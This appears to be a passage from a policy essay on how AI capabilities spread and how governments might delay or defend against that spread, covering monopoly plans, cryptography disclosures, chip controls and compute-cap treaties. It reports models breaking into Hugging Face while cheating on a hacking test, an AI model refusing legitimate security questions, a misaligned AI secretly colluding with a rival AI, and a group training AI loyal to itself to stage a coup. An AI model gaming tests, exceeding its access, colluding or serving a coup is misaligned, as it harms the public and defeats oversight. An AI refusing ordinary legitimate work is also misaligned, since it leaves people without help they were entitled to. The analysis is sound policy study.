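Automated research would also reduce the cost of capabilities the leader already has. *AI 2027* includes an example in which ordinary research halves the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 every year. If AI made that research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. This couldn't continue for long, because the researchers would hit diminishing returns and then hard limits. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the cost might halve five to ten times before levelling off.

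Ten halvings would make the model about a thousand times cheaper to train within five weeks. At the ordinary rate in this example, a group with a hundredth of the original budget would have to wait more than six and a half years to afford it. With the new methods, the group could afford it after about 24 days, provided it had learned them by then. The breakthrough that was supposed to give the leader more time could therefore remove most of the diffusion margin for its older models.

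The plan then depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets. Aschenbrenner thinks Western companies' better algorithms could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He also thinks someone could explain the essential recipe in an hour's phone call, and he expects China to steal it unless security improves a lot. If he's right, the two-year lead in his plan could disappear quickly.

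Stolen weights could be even worse than stolen methods. Clymer points out that attackers can learn an idea from an employee but can't get a model's weights that way, because the weights are an enormous list of numbers. If they steal the weights of an automated researcher, however, they would have whatever the leader had already discovered and could also keep using the model to produce new ideas and speed up their own research.

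A leader might also lose some of its advantage by releasing its models, because other developers could train their own models on the outputs. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than its best one to stay ahead of its competitors. Later, in the slowdown ending, it publicly releases a smaller version of its superhuman AI, instructed to improve public feeling about AI. A leader that wanted to prevent others from training on its models' outputs would have to give up the revenue and political support that such releases bring.

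Secrets might last longer if AI makes the discoveries. A method too complicated for any employee to understand would be hard to pass on in conversation, and some methods would work only on very large clusters. Followers would then gain less, and the leader might have time to improve everyone's defences before its methods leaked. But if the improvements soon run out, the leader's software will stop getting better while other developers are still catching up, and the leader's main remaining advantage will be its larger supply of chips.

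If the leader keeps finding new methods, it can keep pulling ahead even while its older ones spread. But criminals could still get a system as capable as those first considered dangerous, so the leader would have to use its stronger system to protect people.

### A leader that stops everyone else

If the leader can neither keep its methods secret nor defend people against those who use them, it may try to prevent others from catching up. It could take their chips, sabotage their research or threaten them with force. This is the most direct way to make a temporary lead last, and it creates new dangers.

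One risk of such a plan is that a rival may attack before the leader becomes unbeatable. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence to bring complete military dominance, including the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before it could use them. He compares this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000. He also warns that countries would have tremendous incentives to strike first, because they would have only a limited time to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before falling behind for good.

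This makes the timing of his offer to China awkward. The United States would make it once everyone could see it was going to win, which is when China would have the strongest reason to attack. China would also have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country it would soon be unable to resist.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also includes a danger of war. After OpenBrain acquires the other companies' chips, China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. OpenBrain's cyberattacks slow Chinese research by 40%, and the President chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". The peace treaty happens only because China's AI is misaligned and secretly makes a deal with its American counterpart at China's expense, and a real government could hardly plan on that.

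*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner helps create the dangerous world he describes by portraying AI as a contest for national survival. He could reply that China would compete whatever anyone in America wrote. Even so, according to *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a country that starts with cooperation can later switch to seeking an advantage for itself, while the reverse is much harder because the race has already damaged trust. A leader that tries to establish a monopoly and fails may therefore also lose the chance of an agreement.

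The other danger is that the leader succeeds and then misuses its power. In *AI 2027*, control over the world's most powerful AI passes to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President. Some of the people involved fantasise about taking over the world. A small group could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them and have it build successors with the same loyalty. Once the armed forces relied on AI-controlled drones and robots, whoever the AI was loyal to could stage a coup without the cooperation of any soldiers.

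All committee members must approve changes to the AI's instructions, and each can read everything the others ask it. These rules make it harder for members to plot against one another with the AI's help, but they don't protect the public from the committee as a whole. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly either give up its power or keep it indefinitely. By Rodriguez and Cox's description, even the scenario's hopeful ending is a kind of failure, because the endings are human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

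Aschenbrenner makes much the same argument about dictators. He fears that superintelligence would let them lock in their rule with robot police who never rebel, and he admits that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it. He trusts the American constitutional system to restrain its own leaders. That trust is easier to justify while the government still needs the cooperation of millions of soldiers, officials and taxpayers than once AI can replace them. Clymer treats a human takeover that disempowers democratic governments as one of the catastrophes Magma exists to prevent, so a monopoly counts as success for Magma only if somebody outside the company can hold it to account.

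As costs fell, a leader enforcing a monopoly would also have to watch more and more people, eventually perhaps anyone with a powerful computer. The slowdown ending includes a government surveillance system, run by superintelligent AI, that mostly limits itself to fighting real crime, but citizens would have to hope that this didn't change.

In 2026 the team behind *AI 2027* published *AI 2040*, a recommendation that relies on a verified deal between the United States and China. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one principle of *AI 2040* is that several companies in several countries should reach comparable capabilities, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead. This reduces the risk that one group will rule everyone else, but it gives more actors powerful AI from the start, which makes it more important that all of them keep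 to the deal.

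## Preparing defences before a capability spreads

A leader that can't stop a dangerous capability from eventually spreading can still influence how much harm other people will be able to do with it. For example, if hospitals have already fixed the flaws that a hacking model would find, it matters much less who can run the model.

In a 2025 essay, Toner calls the time available for preparing defences an adaptation buffer. It runs from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability to when it becomes widely available. The diffusion margin ends at about the same point but starts when the leader's model gains the capability. The buffer can therefore be longer than the diffusion margin if people forecast the capability well, and it is shorter if nobody notices the capability at first.

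Toner thought one buffer had already started by early 2025. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices real help in creating known biological threats, so in her view work on defences should have been starting too.

### Restricting models and hardening society

Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know how close AGI is can watch the few largest training runs. To keep terrorists from using AI to make smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed capability, which more people can afford every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

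Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* and set out the alternatives. They use the term capability modification for policies that change which AI systems exist or who can use them. Adaptation takes the systems and their spread as given and reduces the harm that follows. They divide adaptation by the point at which it interrupts that harm. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier for the attacker, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage from one that succeeds. The table gives some of their examples for spear phishing (emails written to trick a particular person) and for attacks on infrastructure such as power grids.

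| Kind of adaptation | Spear phishing | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Hide staff names and contact details | Detect intrusions better, agree on cross-border prosecution |
| Defence | Train staff, limit who can open sensitive files | Use AI to find and stop attacks, share warnings |
| Remedy | Plant false documents among the real ones | Keep spare capacity and plans for rapid repair |

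Falling costs make capability modification harder because a rule with a fixed threshold covers more and more developers. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and note that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. A rule written for GPT-3 would have had to cover all of them, and eventually private individuals. Restrictions also hinder good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss virology, which may frustrate a terrorist, also frustrates medical students.

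The cost of many adaptive measures doesn't grow with the number of attackers. Once a company has fixed a flaw in its software, for example, the fix stops the thousandth attacker as well as the first. Other measures, such as police investigations and hospital beds, do have to grow with the number of attacks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risks. They expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they want resilience to become central, with alignment as only one of many defences. They give no spending figures for the claim of neglect, and there is some evidence against it. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal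 resilience". But a commitment doesn't put defences in place, and hospitals and water companies have to do much of that work themselves.

Kapoor and colleagues also think human and organisational change, more than AI progress, sets the pace at which AI transforms society. That is reassuring about some harms, but it makes preparing defences look harder, because a hospital's purchasing committee may well change more slowly than a criminal gang does.

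### How much time a defence needs

Preparation succeeds if the defence is in place before the k-th actor gets the capability:

t(detect) + t(build) + t(deploy) < Tₖ − T₁

The right-hand side is the diffusion margin. The left-hand side is the time it takes to detect the capability, create a defence and get people to use it, counted from the day the leader's model gains the capability. If someone forecasts the capability before that day, t(detect) is negative.

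A software patch is a quick defence. Suppose a developer needs one month to notice that its model can find a serious flaw in hospital software, and the software's maker needs two weeks to write a fix. Suppose also that each month, half of the hospitals that still lack the fix install it, and that the diffusion margin is five months, within the range measured for hacking.

That leaves three and a half months for installation, after which about 9% of hospitals are still exposed. Reducing that to 1% would take more than eight months in total, so by that standard the defence would be three months late. Noticing the flaw immediately would save only one month. Automatic updates would help more in this example. If half of the remaining hospitals installed the fix every week instead of every month, the whole process would take about three months, well inside the margin.

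Publishing a fix may also leave defenders only days to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. An open-weight model did this in the Firefox experiment. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Mantell and Stewart.

Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully trialled vaccine in December, nearly eleven months later. It took about another year for half of the world's population to receive a dose. To respond much faster to an engineered pathogen, governments would need factories, trained staff and tested vaccine designs in place before the attack.

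Suppose that a defence takes 44 months: two to notice the capability, 36 to build the factories, and six to staff and test them. If the cost of the capability falls 16-fold a year, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget gets it about 20 months after the leader, so the defence is two years late. To be on time, construction would have to start 22 months before the leader's model has the capability. If the cost falls only threefold a year, the same group needs about 50 months, and the factories are ready with six months to spare. Whether a slow defence is worth starting can therefore depend on the catch-up rate, which is disputed.

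Governments can partly avoid this problem with general measures. Toner's list for biology includes stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and drugs that work against many pathogens. She presents it as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in biology. In the example, a stockpile of masks that takes a year to fill would be ready after 14 months, before the group gets the capability. Governments don't need to know which pathogen to expect, so they can also start before any model is dangerous.

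### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent case in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them, tests this condition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing messages. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic published the details.

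On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency responsible for code-breaking and for protecting secret government networks, warned that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries, this time about cryptography in current use. It urged the operators of those networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency wants to hurry partly because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and some equipment that people buy today may be impossible to secure later.

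According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA described "a significant threat" in its own notice, but the same day it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weaknesses are hard to exploit now but endanger secrets that must be kept for decades. Outsiders can't check this, because no agency has said which algorithms are affected.

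The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse also said it was separate from a theoretical attack that Anthropic had published that Monday, which targeted the newer kind of cryptography.

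On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they say their researchers separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

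The two companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the American post-quantum standards are unaffected. But they have moved up their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, with an earlier deadline for their critical systems.

The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The companies cite her to support continuing their own work, which serves their interests, but her argument is still good because anyone could find the same weaknesses.

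### What the case says about each margin

Anthropic and OpenAI made discoveries of this kind within a few months of each other, so the runner-up margin seems to have been very short. Its exact length is unknown, and it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. The short margin did little harm because both companies reported what they had found and kept the methods secret. If the second had been a hostile intelligence service, it would have kept the discovery itself secret and used it. No one can be sure that the two companies were first, since a government that had broken a widely used code would have every reason not to mention it.

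The diffusion margin has not ended yet, and its length can only be guessed. Suppose the companies found the weaknesses in October, three months before they planned to release the models, and open models catch up five months after release. Other people could then find the same weaknesses around June 2027. The date could be much later if the work also needs expert cryptographers or a lot of computing power. It could be earlier because every rival now knows from the announcement that there is something to find.

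By that guess, Anthropic and OpenAI would finish their switch just in time, but other organisations have much later deadlines. AiSeek's *NSA、国家安全保障システム全体で耐量子暗号への即時移行を要請* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives 2030 as the year the NSA planned to phase out old equipment and the start of 2031 as the British deadline for the most urgent work. An organisation that kept to either date would be more than two and a half years late.

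Yet this was an unusually favourable case. The companies noticed the capability before they released the models. Most dangerous capabilities also have no finished defence, but here cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and their new algorithms only had to be deployed. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quotes, had written in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the move to those algorithms was already under way.

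Even here, switching to new encryption can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, because the adversary can read them if it later learns to break the old encryption. To protect those messages, the switch had to happen before the adversary recorded them.

Secrecy also hinders defenders, because a company that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't replace that one first. Bitcoin, for example, relies on one kind of mathematics to prove who authorised a payment, and The Rupture Brief points out that the joint statement doesn't say whether that kind is affected. Withholding the details probably lengthens the diffusion margin, but it slows deployment.

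The security agencies advise making the next cryptographic switch easier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility, rather than faith in any one algorithm, as the real measure of readiness. An agile system lets its owner replace the cryptography without replacing the whole product. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is changing faster than people are used to. Agility reduces t(deploy) for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, so it is worth having even if this particular warning turns out to be exaggerated.

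### Giving defenders the model first

To speed up the defence of ordinary software, AI companies have let defenders use a dangerous model before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that Claude Mythos 5 later went to selected security teams and the makers of critical software, and that Anthropic released a separate model, Claude Fable 5, at the same time.

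The World Economic Forum's *AI speeds cybercrime by exposing flaws, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models in June after US authorities raised national security concerns. The company said the government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them, amid concerns that people could bypass the safeguards. Hospitals in many countries run the same software, so an order like this can also block people who would have used the models to protect it.

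By November Anthropic had released new versions of both. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as strong. If Anthropic is right, Fable 5.2 refuses fewer legitimate security questions from ordinary programmers. That matters because most people who maintain software will never be on a list of selected defenders.

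OpenAI took a similar approach in September. Its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking capabilities at first.

Staged access lets defenders start earlier but doesn't delay the day when an open model catches up, so its value depends on how many fixes people install before then. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. They call this period "the defenders' window" in their open letter, which Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)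 quotes. Some signatories sell the models in question and many sell security, but the warning fits the lags that independent groups have measured.

Defenders have found more flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious ones that 21 major software organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, added to a public database. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the record for one month was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. Part of the rise may be because more people are looking. The count leaves out flaws that nobody has made public, and Anthropic says that Glasswing alone has found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

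Disclosing a flaw doesn't protect an organisation until someone installs the fix, however, and a hospital with two technicians has no extra staff to install more of them. If AI finds flaws five times faster and hospitals install fixes at the same speed as before, the number of known but unpatched flaws will grow. That could leave some organisations worse off than if nobody had looked for the flaws.

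### Whether attacks increased

So far, the public doesn't seem to have noticed a wave of attacks. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, and again in September. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one.

This poll result is evidence against the most alarming predictions. If the release of Fable 5 had quickly made crime against ordinary people much more common, a poll like this should have shown it. We would also expect the same result if the safeguards and the early access for defenders were working.

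However, the September poll came too early to show what happens after a capability spreads. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the first open model comparable to Mythos Preview, only at the end of August, so criminals had at most a few weeks to build anything with it before the poll. The poll mostly covers a period when the strongest hacking models were still behind their developers' safeguards.

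Polls can also miss fairly large changes. If each poll had asked 1,000 people and 30% had reported an incident, a rise of less than about four percentage points would be hard to tell from chance, although four points is more than ten million American adults. Changes are even harder to detect when attacks are already common, because an extra attack on someone who gets fraudulent messages every week won't change that person's answer to a yes-or-no question. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that about nine in ten Americans had encountered some kind of cyberattack or attempted scam, and 17% had lost money to a scam.

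An individual may also never learn of an attack on a company or a power grid. Counts of reported attacks, unlike the poll, show a large increase. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which the attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI, has 27 entries for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. But the compilers warn that their list reflects what people noticed and wrote up, and journalists and security firms are now looking much harder for AI. The list therefore can't establish how much attacks have increased, and the poll doesn't rule out an increase.

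Neither source contains much information about rare disasters. A catastrophe that happens once a year on average has about an even chance of not happening in any given eight months. A quiet period as long as the one since April would therefore be weak evidence about the worst attacks, though it might be reassuring about email fraud.

### When the preparation is too slow

Attackers sometimes have such an advantage that even a nearly complete defence achieves very little. Toner's list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers don't unknowingly sell someone the parts of a pathogen. If 950 out of 1,000 suppliers screen their orders, a determined terrorist can try the other 50. Masks still help when some people don't wear them, because a virus spreads more slowly if most people do. Where attackers can look for the weakest point, it makes sense to rely more on defences that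 still work when only partly in place.

Having the stronger model gives a leader only limited protection. Toner thinks the leader could sometimes use its newest model to design vaccines against viruses that an older model helped to create, but the vaccines would still have to be made in a factory.

Defences can also sit unused for years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited two months later, but the attack still disrupted hospitals across England. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit, and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The American post-quantum standards date from 2024, yet even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rich, technically expert and knew what AI could do, had planned to take several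 more years to adopt them. A small water company is unlikely to move faster.

The condition is hardest to meet when nobody notices the capability in time. Toner worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Everyone who had downloaded such a model could use the technique as soon as they learned of it, so the leader would have no head start and the adaptation buffer would be close to zero, however long the usual lag between closed and open models.

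Developers can also underestimate a capability that their tests have already revealed. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had combined at least three previously unknown flaws to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Epoch AI notes that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it, according to Insurance Journal. t(detect) therefore has to include the time people take to believe a warning and act on it.

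Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will always be enough. She would be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, on top of economic disruption and international conflict. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in other people's hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Masks and software patches may do little to stop a system that can find its own way around them.

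## Slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities

Some defences take years to build, so governments may also try to delay other actors' access to a dangerous capability. By the earlier formula, an actor with 1/R of the leader's budget waits ln R / ln g years, where g combines the yearly gains from better methods (a) and cheaper hardware (h). A policy can lengthen the wait by making training more expensive or slowing the fall in its cost. It can also block theft and open release, which let actors avoid the wait, or make it harder to do harm with a capability once somebody has it.

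If the cost of training falls by a factor of g each year, making training m times as expensive adds ln m / ln g years to every group's wait, whatever its budget. Tripling the cost adds a year when g is 3 and about five months when g is 16. Slowing the fall in cost adds more to the wait of groups with smaller budgets. If g drops from 16 to 4, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits 40 months instead of 20, and a group with a ten-thousandth waits 80 instead of 40. The longest delays are for the poorest groups, which governments would also find hardest to identify or bargain with.

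### Controlling chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer and identifies the chips, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against these records. The chips' built-in software could also estimate their location from how long signals take to arrive, and shut them down if they were in a country where they weren't allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

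In the formula, such controls raise the price that buyers of smuggled chips pay. They may also keep those buyers from benefiting from better chips, which removes h from g. For a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget, losing h adds nine months to the wait if methods improve 3× a year, but less than two months if they improve 16×. Most of the fall in cost comes from better methods, which chip controls don't restrict.

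Controls work better if they limit how many chips a group can get at any price. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on benchmarks, which is a good reason to expect a group with few chips to have a weaker model than a group with many. But the correlation is little help in predicting how long the weakness will last, because the same few chips can train a better model each year.

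Governments also have to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start counting chips in data centres and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location need better protection against tampering, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for hidden data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow.

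Distributed training, in which several sites work together on one model, makes limits on training harder to enforce, because a country could split a forbidden run among data centres that each look too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving small groups of chips (128, for example) fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange the large volumes of data that joint training requires. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the methods in their report needed years of development.

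### Keeping finished models from spreading

A group that steals or downloads a model doesn't pay to train it, so making training more expensive doesn't delay the group. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their weights well enough to prevent theft by terrorists and leaks by employees acting on principle. They think keeping out the most capable states is implausible. Trying to do so could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff at most American AI companies.

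They worry more about a model that anyone can download than about one that a rival state has stolen, because terrorists are far more likely to use it to make a biological weapon. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

Suppose that an open model matches the leader after five months, as GLM-5.3 roughly did in hacking. Without that release, if g is 16, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait 20 months to reach the same capability, and a group with a ten-thousandth would wait 40. Preventing the release would therefore delay the first group by 15 months and the second by 35, far more than tripling the price of chips would.

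But this works only if every developer able to make such a release holds back. If one refuses and is two months behind the others, the delay is two months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a rule for American companies alone would probably add very little delay. It would still take open models away from researchers who want to study them and from firms that don't want to depend on a supplier. A ban limited to virology would do less harm, though it would also have to cover general models that someone could easily train further in virology.

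Protecting the leader's own weights, too, slows the spread of a capability only until an equally capable open model exists. After that, a thief who wants the capability has no reason to steal the weights.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He lists fifteen developments and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Governments could reverse a refusal to allow foreign inspections, for instance, but would struggle to collect chips that had already spread around the world. He rates continued algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

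Barnett gives no separate argument for the rating of algorithmic progress, but the reason is probably that a method is knowledge. A government can seize a data centre, but it can't make thousands of researchers forget how to train a model with a third of the compute, and the published papers remain available. A policy that reduces *a*, the rate of algorithmic progress, can therefore keep a capability at its current cost but can't restore the previous year's higher cost.

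He argues for acting before a dangerous model exists because training is easier to restrain than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Governments therefore have to watch only a small number of very large sites to restrain training, but to restrain use they would have to watch every cluster big enough to run the model.

Deleting the model wouldn't reassure a suspicious rival either, because nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy is gone. During training, developers spread copies of the weights across many machines and save intermediate versions. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy would be easy to hide.

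Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a dangerous successor. Leading companies already use their models for AI research, so by this standard, part of the window may have passed.

He admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. They could track chips, keep the number of chip producers small, require companies to report what their models can do, and start exchanging information with China. They could also encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. None of these steps would halt AI development. Uncertainty about where the points of no return lie is a good reason for such fairly modest steps, but a weaker one for an immediate halt, because the same uncertainty would have justified a halt at almost any time in the past decade.

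### A cap on training compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed draft treaty, and Barnett's paper builds on it. Its co-authors, including Aaron Scher, who measured the catch-up rate, and Barnett, all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

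The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models, including some whose training exceeded the cap. One of these is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and is free for anyone to download.

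A cap keeps a capability out of everyone's reach until better methods bring the required compute below the limit, but it doesn't change the capability's cost. Suppose a dangerous capability would take 10²⁷ operations with the methods available when the treaty starts. The table shows, for different rates of algorithmic progress, how long the cap would keep it out of reach and how soon the coalition would have to cut the 16-chip limit to a single chip to keep up with better methods.

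| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (a) | Years until the capability fits under the cap | Years until the 16-chip limit shrinks to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, but no row of the table shows one that long. They therefore also propose a ban on research that would make general AI models more capable. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for them. Steady progress gradually makes the cap less effective. A sudden advance can weaken it with little warning; the transformer, for example, saved about two years' worth of compute at once. And a quite different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would be irrelevant.

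The treaty uses the old estimate of 3× a year for steady progress. Scher's own measurements, published the following month, gave a median of 16×. The higher estimate strengthens the argument for restricting research and makes the rest of the treaty look more fragile.

The 16-chip limit illustrates the problem. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen running at half speed would do about 2.5 × 10²³ in a year. Scher had forecast that by September 2026, 1.9 × 10²³ operations would be enough to train a model that matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, one of the best open models of a year before. A group with the right methods and enough memory could do that in nine months on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Training without approval would break the treaty, but inspectors might never know.

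To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only familiar methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But secret research by a few people leaves much less trace than a data centre. Barnett also concedes that rules for human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research.

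Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist.

### Letting compute grow while slowing methods

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries reach the deal in 2029 and let AI improve under joint supervision. In 2035 they pause AI at the level of top human experts and use it to work on alignment.

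Unlike the MIRI treaty, *AI 2040* lets training runs keep growing, from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² in 2035, while governments hold back improvements in methods. The reasoning is that a secret project can copy methods but not data centres, so it will fall behind if progress comes mainly from computing power that both sides can see.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how verification would work. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

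That estimate depends heavily on slowing improvement in methods. Roughly, a project with 1.5% of the leader's compute takes about 18 months to match one of the leader's earlier models if methods improve 16× a year, and almost four years if they improve 3× a year. The wait would exceed ten years only if methods improved by less than about 1.5× a year. A hidden project could also be dangerous long before it had a decisive advantage, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen.

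Alexander accepts that the deal can't last forever. Once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers and neither country could verify the other's compliance. He thinks stopping this entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", so the plan is meant to finish its work within a few decades at most.

Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the unused computing power makes a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise last a year would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Methods that researchers had discovered but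 weren't allowed to use would speed it up further.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the debate, mentions a reply called mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed. This might deter a government from cheating. But if the intelligence explosion took less than a day, the other side would have only hours to notice, decide and act.

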